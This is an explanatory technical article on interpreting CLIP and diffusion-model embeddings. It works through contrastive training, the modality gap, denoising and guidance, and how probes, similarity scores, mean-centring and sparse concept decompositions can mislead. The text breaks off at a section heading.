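# Interpreting CLIP and diffusion models through their embeddings: visual attributes, encoder comparison and the denoising process

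## What are the embeddings in CLIP and in a diffusion model?

An embedding is a vector, a list of usually several hundred to a few thousand numbers, that a neural network computes for an image, a text or a piece of either. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of such networks, called encoders. One computes embeddings for images and the other for captions, so that a program can compare the two. In text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, a text encoder turns a prompt into vectors, which guide a second network as it turns random noise into a picture.

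Training sets all the numbers in an embedding, and nobody assigns a meaning to any single one. An embedding might be, for example, a list of 768 unlabelled decimals. Interpreting it means using those decimals to recover properties a person can name, such as that the sofa is red, that it is leather, or that the picture is a watercolour. Researchers call these properties attributes.

### How CLIP gets its vectors

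Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They first tried a network that predicted each caption word by word, but it learned slowly because people describe the same photograph in many ways. They then chose the easier task of matching N images to their N captions in each batch. The image and text encoders turn their inputs into vectors, and the training program compares every image with every caption. Their batches of 32,768 pairs required about a billion comparisons each, of which only 32,768 were correct matches. Training adjusts both encoders to increase the similarity of the correct pairs and reduce that of all the others.

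The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). Suppose an image has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and two captions have the embeddings (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1). All three vectors have length 3. For the first caption, the top of the fraction is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. For the second, it is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so the cosine is 4/9, or about 0.44, and the first caption is the closer match. CLIP rescales every vector to length 1 beforehand, so only their direction affects the comparison.

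Written out, the loss for matching images to captions is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of image i and $y_j$ that of caption j. The fraction is the share of probability that goes to the right caption. A twin formula matches captions to images, and CLIP trains on the average of the two. The number τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss separates close scores; it is itself a trained quantity, which began at 0.07 and ended at 0.01.

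After training, CLIP can classify a picture without any further examples. The picture is compared with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine with the picture's embedding is chosen. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. This makes CLIP convenient for interpretation, because text can label a direction among the image vectors.

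Research in this field also often uses two other encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Meta trained DINOv2 on images alone, to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture. Google's SigLIP learned from images with text, like CLIP, but with a loss that classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch.

### The gap between images and texts

CLIP's image and text encoders produce vectors with the same number of entries, and these are usually said to share a space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 photographs with their captions and found all the image vectors in one region of that space and all the text vectors in another. The vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. This separation is usually called the modality gap.

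Matching pairs still score higher than mismatched ones, but not by much. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.243 between generated pictures of road-building hazards and their own descriptions, against 0.178 for 22,200 mismatched pairs. All the pictures come from one trade, so even a wrong description fits a little, and a more varied collection would probably show a wider margin. Dividing the difference of 0.065 by CLIP's temperature of 0.01 gives 6.5. Since $e^{6.5}$ is about 665, the loss gives the right caption about 665 times the weight of an average wrong one.

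Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.47 between the vectors of arbitrary photographs from CLIP's image encoder, and 0.51 between those of arbitrary captions. Raw cosines can easily mislead, because two unrelated photographs can score far higher than a photograph and its own description. The figures come from different image sets, so the comparison is rough, but it is safe enough to treat 0.25 as a respectable score between an image and a text and a very low one between two images.

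There is some dispute about why the gap exists. Liang and colleagues attribute it partly to initialization. An untrained network's outputs already lie in a narrow cone, two encoders with different random weights start in different cones, and the loss then keeps them apart. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two encoders identical initial weights and fed both of them handwritten digits, so that there was no gap at first and no difference between pictures and words could cause one. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated almost at once. They argue that the loss rewards distance from wrong partners, and that with two independent encoders the easy way to get this distance is to move one whole set away from the other. The loss alone can therefore open a gap, but how much each cause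 contributes in CLIP is harder to say, since their digit encoders were tiny, with 48 numbers per embedding.

A related weakness, which matters more for anyone who sorts images by their embeddings, is that CLIP's loss never compares an image with another image, or a caption with another caption. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that even when two captions are the same distance from an image, training doesn't fix the distance between them. Similarities between images are a by-product of training, so although they are often useful, they need checking.

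### One vector for the whole, or one for each part

So far "the embedding" has meant a single summary vector, but the encoders also compute many others. CLIP's text encoder splits a caption into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one vector per token through all its layers. The summary is the vector at the end-of-text marker, after a final linear step maps it into the shared space. The transformer versions of the image encoder likewise cut the picture into square patches and keep one vector per patch, plus an extra one that becomes the summary.

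The loss applies only to the summary vectors. Patch and word vectors learn whatever helps the summary and aren't trained to match a caption on their own. In CLIP's text encoder, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so in "a red leather sofa" the vector at "sofa" can encode its color, but the vector at "red" can't encode which object is red. The end marker comes after the whole phrase, so its vector can draw on every word.

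Retrieval and classification use the summary vector, while image generators mostly use the individual token vectors. Some generators use both. For example, SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, receives token vectors from two text encoders and a summary vector from one of them.

### From noise to a picture

The makers of a diffusion model train it on pictures that they have spoiled with noise. To make a training example, they take a clean picture $z_0$ and mix in random noise ε:

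$$z_t=\alpha_t z_0+\sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much noise is added. The image is nearly clean at small $t$ and becomes only noise at the largest $t$. A network called the denoiser takes the noisy image, $t$ and the caption, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction.

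Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. On each pass, the denoiser predicts the noise, a fixed rule removes a portion of it, and the result goes back into the denoiser. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, used 28 passes with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) takes 50, or 16 in a version the company retrained for speed.

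Most of these models work on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels. For *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, whose design underlies Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained a pair of networks separate from the diffusion model. One compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and drops detail that people hardly notice. The other, the decoder, turns a latent back into a picture. Noise is then added and removed entirely in the latent, which saves a great deal of computation. In SDXL, a picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes a latent 128 positions wide, so each position stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels.

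Denoisers come in two main designs. Older ones are U-Nets, which shrink the latent in stages to a narrow middle layer and then enlarge it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Newer ones are transformers, which cut the latent into patches and update one vector per patch in a long stack of similar blocks. The middle layer of a U-Net is an obvious place to look for condensed meaning when interpreting the model, but transformers have no such bottleneck.

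### How the prompt steers the picture

In Rombach and colleagues' design the prompt enters through layers of cross-attention:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries, which are the rows of Q, come from positions in the latent, while the keys K and values V come from the prompt's token vectors. At each position, the layer compares the query with every token's key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then mixes the tokens' values using those weights and uses the mixture to update the vector at that position. For example, a position where the sofa is forming may take most of its mixture from "sofa" and "red".

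Many transformer denoisers have no separate layer for combining the prompt with the image. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes how Qwen-Image passes text tokens and image tokens through one joint attention step in each block. The prompt's vectors therefore keep changing inside the denoiser, partly under the influence of the unfinished image, whereas in the older design every layer uses the same fixed vectors from the text encoder.

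Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence. At each step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the rule for two video generators, and for noise prediction it reads

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\varnothing}+s\,(\epsilon_{c}-\epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

If the model predicts 0.2 for one entry of the latent with the empty prompt and 0.5 with the real prompt, a guidance scale s of 8 gives 0.2 + 8 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.6, far above both predictions. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) used a scale of 8 for the sample pictures comparing its model with earlier versions. An attribute can therefore look strong in a finished picture partly because guidance multiplied a small difference between the two predictions.

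Stable Diffusion's versions use different text encoders to turn the prompt into vectors. Podell and colleagues report that versions 1.4 and 1.5 use CLIP's text encoder, while 2.0 and 2.1 use the one from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. SDXL uses one encoder of each kind and concatenates their outputs, giving 2,048 numbers per token. Versions 3 and 3.5 keep two CLIP-type encoders and add T5, a language model trained only on text.

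The newest generators have mostly switched to large language models to encode prompts, many of which accept images as well as text. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) couples its denoiser to a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a frozen Qwen3-VL in the same role. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses the language part of Qwen3-VL and joins vectors from several of its layers. *Lens* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS, partly so that a generator trained on English captions can follow prompts in other languages.

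This limits how far older findings apply to newer models. Much of the published work on prompt embeddings concerns Stable Diffusion versions whose prompt vectors come from CLIP, which was trained together with a matching image encoder. GPT-OSS has no matching image encoder, so we can't directly compute the cosine similarity between its vectors and an image's. The denoisers have changed as well. *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 81 studies found in searches up to March 2025, and the vast majority of the models in them were U-Nets. However, Qwen-Image-2.0's developers still use CLIP to remove training pairs whose image and caption do not match.

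### The predicted clean image

Halfway through generation the latent is still full of noise, and decoding it directly gives a noisy picture. But the denoiser has just estimated the noise, so one can subtract that estimate and see what picture it implies. Rearranging the mixing formula gives

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sigma_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

Suppose one entry of a clean latent is 1.0 and the noise there is 0.5, with $\alpha_t$ = 0.8 and $\sigma_t$ = 0.6. The noisy entry is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If a denoiser predicts the noise exactly, the clean estimate is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 1.0. If it predicts 0.4 instead, the estimate is (1.1 − 0.24) / 0.8 = 1.075, an error of 0.075. Early in generation, when $\alpha_t$ = 0.1 and $\sigma_t$ = 0.995, the same error of 0.1 in the predicted noise shifts the clean estimate by about 1.0, which is about 13 times as much.

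Even a perfect denoiser would give blurred previews at that stage, because many different clean pictures could have led to the same noisy latent. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the best possible prediction is an average of the noise each picture would imply. This makes the predicted clean image an average of those pictures. If the sofa might still turn out red or blue, the preview may well show something in between. The preview summarizes the images that are still possible rather than showing a faint version of the final one.

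Some newer denoisers predict a velocity, a weighted combination of the noise and the clean latent, instead of the noise alone. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) gives the conversion for one common choice, $v=\alpha_t\epsilon-\sigma_t z_0$. In the example above, v is −0.2, and 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.6 × (−0.2) gives the same clean latent as before, 1.0.

### Where one can read a vector

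Researchers have four main places to look, and the same word, "embedding", may refer to any of them.

- The layers of the text encoder hold one vector per token, before any picture exists. An attribute that shows up here came from the prompt. The choice of layer matters: SDXL reads the last but one, while *i1* (2026), a recipe for an open generator, takes the last.
- The output of an image encoder such as CLIP's or DINOv2's gives a summary of a finished picture, whether a camera or a generator made it. Its patch vectors add some sense of place.
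- The blocks of the denoiser produce a fresh set of vectors (activations) at every denoising step, one for each position in the latent. They are the closest thing to a record of the picture in the making, and a bulky one: Yamamoto and colleagues put the usual number at around 1,000 positions per block for high-resolution models, before one multiplies by blocks and steps.
- An outside encoder can read the intermediate images. One decodes the predicted clean latent at each step and passes the result through CLIP or DINOv2, which gives a series of comparable vectors for one generation.

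The last of these is the easiest and the most indirect. It measures what an outside encoder can detect in a preview. That encoder was trained mostly on ordinary pictures, so it may be less reliable on a preview that is a blurred average. When it fails to find an attribute, the denoiser's own activations may still contain it. The noisy latent is another candidate, and Lakhani and colleagues warn that the literature uses "latent space" loosely for noisy images, compressed latents and internal activations. Two papers that claim to find colour in "the latent space" may have studied different objects.

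### What a heat map leaves out

The most familiar way to explain an image model is a heat map, which colours the pixels that contributed most to an output. In a diffusion model, the cross-attention weights provide one with almost no extra computation, because they show which positions drew on each word. But a heat map only shows location. Suppose CLIP gives a high score to the caption "a red leather sofa" and the map highlights the sofa. The colour, material and shape occupy the same pixels, so the map would look much the same whichever of them produced the score. Some attributes, such as a watercolour style or a melancholy mood, have no particular location at all.

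Researchers who study embeddings want to know what information the vector contains, which requires other tools. They can train a probe, a small model that predicts an attribute such as "leather" from the vector alone, or use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few learned directions, which they then try to name. They can also compare the vectors that two encoders produce for the same pictures, or plot the vectors from many half-finished generations on a single map with a method such as t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other.

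An embedding vector comes with no labels, so each name given to a direction is a hypothesis that needs its own test. According to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, text explanations of embeddings have so far dealt mainly with simple concepts such as colour and location, and it is unclear whether they can describe more abstract ones, such as physical laws.

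## How can one tell whether an embedding carries a given attribute?

One way to test whether embeddings carry an attribute such as "leather" is to train a probe to tell embeddings of leather sofas from those of fabric sofas. Another is to embed the word "leather" with CLIP's text encoder and measure how similar each picture's embedding is to it. The second method doesn't need the labelled examples that a probe does, but it requires a text encoder that matches the image encoder, whereas a probe works on any encoder.

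### Training a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an embedding z by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(z)=\sigma(w\cdot z+b),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

With z = (1, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the total is 1 and the probability of leather is about 0.73. The encoder stays frozen, and training adjusts only w and b, to minimize

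$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{z\in Z^+}\log p(z)-\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{z\in Z^-}\log\bigl(1-p(z)\bigr)$$

where $Z^+$ holds the $n_+$ embeddings with the attribute and $Z^-$ the $n_-$ without it. The labels are usually yes-or-no tags, though some probing of Stable Diffusion uses people's ratings. Researchers often treat the trained w as the attribute's direction in embedding space.

A probe with more weights than training examples can fit almost any set of labels, so its accuracy on those examples is weak evidence that the embedding carries the attribute. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on held-out images was 81%, where guessing gives 50%.

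Shuffling the labels shows what the procedure scores when there is no attribute to find. One assigns the "leather" tags at random, then trains and tests as before. If 70% of the test pictures carry the tag, a probe that always predicts "leather" scores 70%, so the real probe has to score higher. If the same sofa appears in several photographs, they should all get the same random tag. A score above chance then means that the probe is memorizing particular sofas.

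Neither control catches a probe that has learned something correlated with the attribute. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested for this by collecting images that a probe had wrongly accepted, such as pictures without a horse that the horse probe classified as horses. They then trained new probes with these mistakes as the positive examples. Although their training images didn't contain the object, the new probes averaged 74% at detecting it, compared with 81% for the normal probes. The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". So a good part of what a horse probe detects may be fields and fences. The experiment used ResNet-50 and only 100 training images, so the share may well differ for CLIP or larger training sets, but held-out accuracy alone would not reveal it. Testing the probe on images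 that show the usual surroundings without the attribute would, for example fabric sofas in the sort of room that normally has a leather one.

### Information that is present but unused

Even a probe that has found the right attribute shows only that the information is available in the embedding. The probe learns its own weights, and the model may not apply similar ones anywhere.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP embeddings encode which colour belongs to which object. They used synthetic scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube, and trained one probe per shape to predict its colour from eight options. No pairing of colour and shape appeared in both the training and the test data. The probes reached an accuracy of 0.96 on image embeddings and 1.00 on text embeddings.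 But when CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, using cosine similarity, its accuracy was 0.56, barely above the 0.50 expected by chance. Both embeddings contain the information about which object is red, but their cosine similarity barely reflects it. Applying a single linear map to the text embeddings improved the matching without retraining the encoders.

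The chance level for these probes is 0.12, but this baseline is easy to beat, because a probe that detected only which two colours were present could be right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore also trained encoders to recognize colours without tying them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. Probes on CLIP score higher in both cases, but for text the margin is much smaller than the comparison with 0.12 suggests.

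To show that a model uses an attribute, one has to change the part of the vector that encodes it and see whether the output changes accordingly.

### Measuring similarity to a name

The similarity test has no training step. For an image embedding v and the embedding $t_j$ of the j-th attribute phrase, the score is

$$s_j=100\cos(v,t_j)$$

The factor 100 is the inverse of CLIP's temperature of 0.01. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. There is no training set to overfit, but the score has no natural zero, so one can interpret a score of 24 for "leather" only by comparing it with the scores of pictures without leather.

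That comparison is often unreliable. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares CLIP scores for images that contain a concept with scores for images merely associated with it. It reports failure rates of 40 to 50%, where a failure means that the images without the concept score higher. The score for a name can also depend on related attributes, such as colour. Gare and colleagues collected fruit in unusual colours, and CLIP's accuracy at naming the fruit fell from 81% to 51%. Yellow aubergines, for example, moved closer to "lemon".

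One control is to replace the attribute with random words and see whether accuracy falls. In a popular method, a language model describes each class, and CLIP then scores prompts such as "strawberry, which is red". CLIP reached 59.5% on ImageNet with such descriptions, against 55.3% with the bare class names. This gain doesn't by itself show that CLIP recognizes the attributes, because Gare and colleagues cite earlier work in which random words did just as well, provided the class name stayed in the prompt. When they deleted the class name and kept the descriptions, accuracy fell to 15.5%. Choosing descriptions from the same pool by how well they matched training images raised this to 19.4%, and a larger pool raised it to 23.8%. The attribute phrases alone therefore help identify the class, but far less than one would infer from the 59.5%.

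### An image rewritten as 1,024 similarities

Scoring an embedding against a list of phrases produces a new vector in which every entry has a readable label. Gare and colleagues did this with a version of CLIP whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers, replacing each embedding with its similarities to up to 1,024 attribute phrases. They trained linear probes on the new vectors to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and also tested the probes on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

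| What the probe receives | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Raw CLIP embedding | 73.10% | 52.15% |
| Similarities to phrases from three combined pools | 71.05% | 46.61% |
| Similarities to phrases from one pool of 634 | 69.83% | 42.61% |
| Similarities to random strings | 65.37% | 37.26% |

The best pool's high accuracy on ImageNet is weak evidence that its phrases explain the embedding. That pool loses only two points, but the meaningless strings in the last row trail it by only 5.7 points and keep 89% of the raw embedding's accuracy.

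Some algebra shows why. Stack the phrase embeddings as the rows of a matrix T, so that the similarities are Tv, apart from the factor of 100. A probe with weights W then computes

$$W(Tv)=(WT)v$$

which is simply another linear probe on v. The reverse also holds. If T has 1,024 independent rows, it has an inverse, and a probe on the similarities can reproduce any probe on the raw embedding by undoing T first. What the phrases mean never enters into it.

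It is therefore odd that random strings lose anything. The reason is probably that T is hard to undo. Suppose two phrases have embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). To recover the second entry of v, a probe computes $(s_2-0.8\,s_1)/0.6$, which needs weights below 2. For more similar phrases, such as (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), it needs weights of about 10, and ordinary training tends to keep weights small. Random strings may well sit closer together in CLIP's space than real phrases do. Part of the 5.7-point gap could therefore reflect how widely the phrases are spread, though Gare and colleagues take it as a sign that the vocabulary's meaning matters.

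A vocabulary of real but irrelevant words would help to separate the two. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tried this on a related design, the concept bottleneck model, which predicts a class only from scores for named concepts so that a person can read the reasons for each decision. If the steps from embedding to scores and from scores to class are both linear, they collapse into a single probe, as above. Such a model exceeded 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet when its concepts were terms from Roman law, and also when they were random strings. They put a non-linear step before the concept scores so that the choice of concepts affects the accuracy.

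Non-linearity doesn't prevent every kind of leak. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a model that could still classify pictures correctly from one or two concepts after the concept names were replaced with nonsense such as "bird pizza". The leak came from the labelling step, which tied each phrase to particular classes in advance.

The 71.05% therefore supports only the narrower claim that the similarities preserve nearly everything a linear classifier can get from the embedding. It doesn't show whether the "ripe" entry tracks ripeness, which would have to be tested with pictures of ripe and unripe fruit. The entries also overlap, since anything that scores high on "ripe" tends to score high on "red" too. SpLiCE avoids some of this overlap by rewriting each embedding as a weighted list of only a few concepts.

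### Colour survives in CLIP's text vector better than position

Random strings control for meaning. Another useful baseline for text embeddings is a plain count of the words in the caption. Garg and Shani (2026) used it in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* to compare how well CLIP's text encoder keeps colours and spatial relations.

They built captions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed annotations, and made a copy of each with one thing changed. "A light is outside a shop" became "A light is inside a shop", and a yellow shirt became green. A linear probe learned to predict the colour or the relation from the vector at the end-of-text marker, using only original captions. Garg and Shani then tested it on changed captions from images it had not seen. The score is

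$$\text{score}=\Pr[\text{the probe predicts the new label}]-\frac{1}{K}$$

where K is the number of options: 12 colours or 16 relations. Zero is chance. They then trained the same kind of probe on word counts, which shows how much a reader could get from the words without any context.

For single sentences, the colour score was 0.765 from CLIP's vector and 0.784 from the word counts, so CLIP kept 98% of the measured signal. For spatial relations, the scores were 0.487 and 0.938, so it kept 52%. Without the correction for chance, the probe on CLIP's vector named the new colour about 85% of the time and the new relation about 55%. With captions of up to five sentences, CLIP kept 94% of the colour signal and 19% of the relation signal, so much of the loss, but not all of it, comes from encoding several sentences in one vector.

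A more flexible probe, a small neural network, hardly raised the spatial score on the longer captions, so the summary vector is unlikely to contain the relation in a form that a linear probe can't read. A probe at the relation word's own position identified the word almost perfectly, which suggests that much of this information is lost between that position and the summary vector. Image generators that use CLIP's individual token vectors may therefore still receive a relation that the summary vector has lost.

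An embedding may also show that a caption contains "on" without showing which object is on top. Garg and Shani swapped the two objects, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat", and trained a probe to tell original captions from swapped ones. It scored 0.574, compared with exactly 0.5 for word counts. Some of that small margin may come from plausibility, since cats sit on mats far more often than mats sit on cats.

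### What subtracting a mean does to two attributes

Unrelated captions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 in CLIP, so similarity scores for different attributes tend to bunch together. One remedy is to subtract the mean embedding, which removes what all the vectors share. Heterogeneous CLIPScore subtracts the mean image embedding from each image embedding and the mean attribute embedding from each attribute embedding before computing the cosine.

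Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026), in *RA-ClipScore*, show what happens when the list has only two attributes, with embeddings a and b. The mean is (a + b)/2, and subtracting it leaves

$$a-\frac{a+b}{2}=\frac{a-b}{2},\qquad b-\frac{a+b}{2}=-\frac{a-b}{2}$$

The two results are exact opposites, whatever a and b stand for. Suppose "sofa" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and "couch" has (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.96, which is high, as it should be for synonyms. The mean is (0.7, 0.7), and subtracting it gives (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), with a cosine of −1. An image whose centred embedding is (3, 1) now scores 0.45 for "sofa" and −0.45 for "couch", and any image that scores positively for one word gets an equally negative score for the other.

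Longer lists weaken the effect without removing it, because the centred vectors always add up to zero. If the vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between two of them is −1/(m − 1) for m attributes, which is −0.2 for six. Using the same pictures throughout, Lu and colleagues started with a list of six attributes and found that removing "long hair" cut the score for "short hair" to nearly zero, while removing "elder" almost doubled the score for "young".

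How much centring hurts depends on the task. When Lu and colleagues classified celebrity faces with some irrelevant attributes on the list, the centred score was 79.30% accurate and plain CLIP similarity was 79.44% accurate. Centring helped to detect local features such as eyeglasses. Their own score, which avoids the shared mean by comparing each attribute with its negation ("a photo of" against "a photo without"), reached 79.75%. A single centred score, such as one for "young", can't be interpreted without the list it came from. A mean over a large, fixed vocabulary would at least stop the score from changing with each new list.

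### Why human and AI-made paintings separate

Principal component analysis also starts by subtracting a mean, then finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) applied it to CLIP embeddings of museum paintings mixed with AI-generated ones. The two groups largely separated along the first two directions, although the method uses no labels. These directions were computed from this collection and may not matter for CLIP embeddings in general. As with any unnamed direction, one still has to work out which attribute each represents.

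Asperti first tried to remove the separation between the groups. Turning the pictures grey moved the groups only slightly closer together, so colour explains at most a small part of the separation. Shrinking the pictures to 112 pixels wide and enlarging them again preserved most of the separation, but at 24 pixels the groups merged. A classifier trained on small crops, a tenth of the picture's shorter side, did no better than chance, while one trained on crops of 40% reached 94% accuracy. The cue therefore seems to be neither very fine detail nor the overall composition.

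Asperti also tested whether file format mattered by resaving every picture as a PNG, and the embeddings were identical. This rules out differences in how the files load, but PNG preserves every pixel, so any traces of earlier compression would have survived. The test at 112 pixels is better evidence against compression traces as the explanation, since shrinking removes most fine traces.

Simple measurements of brightness and contrast explained little. Scattering features, which measure the strength of edges and textures at several scales and how the scales interact, gave the best interpretable explanation. Scattering responses were consistently stronger for AI-made paintings. A linear model on these features explained up to 41% of the variance along the first direction and 49% along the second, and a small neural network explained about 60% along each.

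Asperti then went from prediction to intervention by testing whether changing those features would move a picture along the first direction. The results were weaker. Optimizing the pixels directly through CLIP moved pictures by 0.079 on average, though people could hardly see the changes. Optimizing them through the scattering models moved them by at most 0.020, about a quarter as far. Better prediction did not produce more movement, since a network that explained 54% of the variance moved pictures by 0.020 and one that explained 60% moved them by 0.015.

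Much of what the direction represents therefore remains unidentified. The nearly invisible changes show that CLIP is sensitive to changes along it, but small tailored changes can shift most neural networks, and these need not resemble whatever sets real paintings apart. Asperti can't rule out that the generators added hidden watermarks. The human paintings are also photographs or scans of physical objects, while the AI-made ones were digital from the start, and it would be worth testing whether this simpler difference plays a role.

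## How can a CLIP embedding be written as a short list of concepts?

To avoid the overlapping entries in a list of similarities, several methods rebuild the embedding v as a sum,

$$v\approx w_1c_1+w_2c_2+\dots$$

where each c is the vector of one concept, each w sets how much of it to add, and nearly all the weights are zero. The concepts with non-zero weights form the short list. Researchers call the full set of concept vectors a dictionary. Some fill it with CLIP's embeddings of ordinary words, so that every entry has a name from the start, while others let a network learn the entries and look for names afterwards.

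### A dictionary of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, built their dictionary from words. For each image, SpLiCE looks for the weights that minimize

$$\|Cw-v\|^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

The columns of C are the word vectors, so Cw is the rebuilt embedding and the first term is its squared distance from the original. The second term penalizes larger weights, so a word enters the list only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. Weights can't be negative, because a negative amount of "tiger" in a picture would be hard to interpret.

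Suppose the dictionary has three perpendicular word vectors of length 1, for "sofa", "leather" and "beach". An image's embedding has components $v_j$ of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 along them, and the penalty 2λ is 0.4. Because the vectors are perpendicular, each weight can be found separately by minimizing $(w-v_j)^2+0.4w$. The minimum is at $w=v_j-0.2$, which gives 0.6 for "sofa" and 0.4 for "leather". For "beach" it gives −0.1, but weights can't be negative, so the weight is set to 0 and the word is left off the list. The two remaining weights are each 0.2 too small. SpLiCE then rescales the rebuilt embedding to length 1, which corrects its length but not the proportions of the two words.

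SpLiCE differs most from a list of similarities when word vectors overlap, as real ones do. Suppose "sofa" is (0.8, 0.6), "couch" is (0.6, 0.8), and an image has the same embedding as "sofa". The image's similarity is 1 to "sofa" and 0.96 to "couch". With the same penalty as before, SpLiCE gives "sofa" a weight of 0.8 and "couch" a weight of 0, because adding "couch" would reduce the remaining error by less than it would increase the penalty. This keeps the list short, but it also makes a missing word poor evidence that the concept is absent from the image.

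Bhalla and colleagues took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs. They removed near-synonyms (concepts whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9) and phrases whose vector was close to the average of their two words' vectors. With a suitable penalty, most images get a list of 5 to 20 concepts.

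The gap between image and text embeddings would normally make this approach fail, because a sum of word vectors with positive weights stays in the region of words. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from each image and the average word embedding from each word, then rescales the results to length 1. To turn a list of concepts back into an ordinary embedding, it adds the image average back. SpLiCE computes the word average over the whole vocabulary, which avoids the problem that Lu and colleagues found with short lists.

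SpLiCE also assumes that the embedding of a scene is roughly a sum of the embeddings of its contents, which holds approximately for images and better for text. Bhalla and colleagues pasted two ImageNet pictures into opposite corners of a blank canvas and fitted the embedding of the whole as a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. The weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to an even mixture, and the cosine between the fit and the real embedding was 0.76. For joined captions, the cosine was 0.88. The image result is weaker evidence than it looks, because unrelated photographs already have similar embeddings. If any two have a cosine of 0.47, as Liang and colleagues found for CLIP, the best mixture of two unrelated photographs matches a third with a cosine of about 0.55.

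The lists are useful for auditing a dataset. In CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled pictures, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". Bhalla and colleagues checked the class's 600 images and found that at least 70 showed women who were in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. They also edited the lists for celebrity portraits by setting "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The edit therefore mainly removed information about glasses, though some evidently remains in other concepts.

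### What the vocabulary can't name

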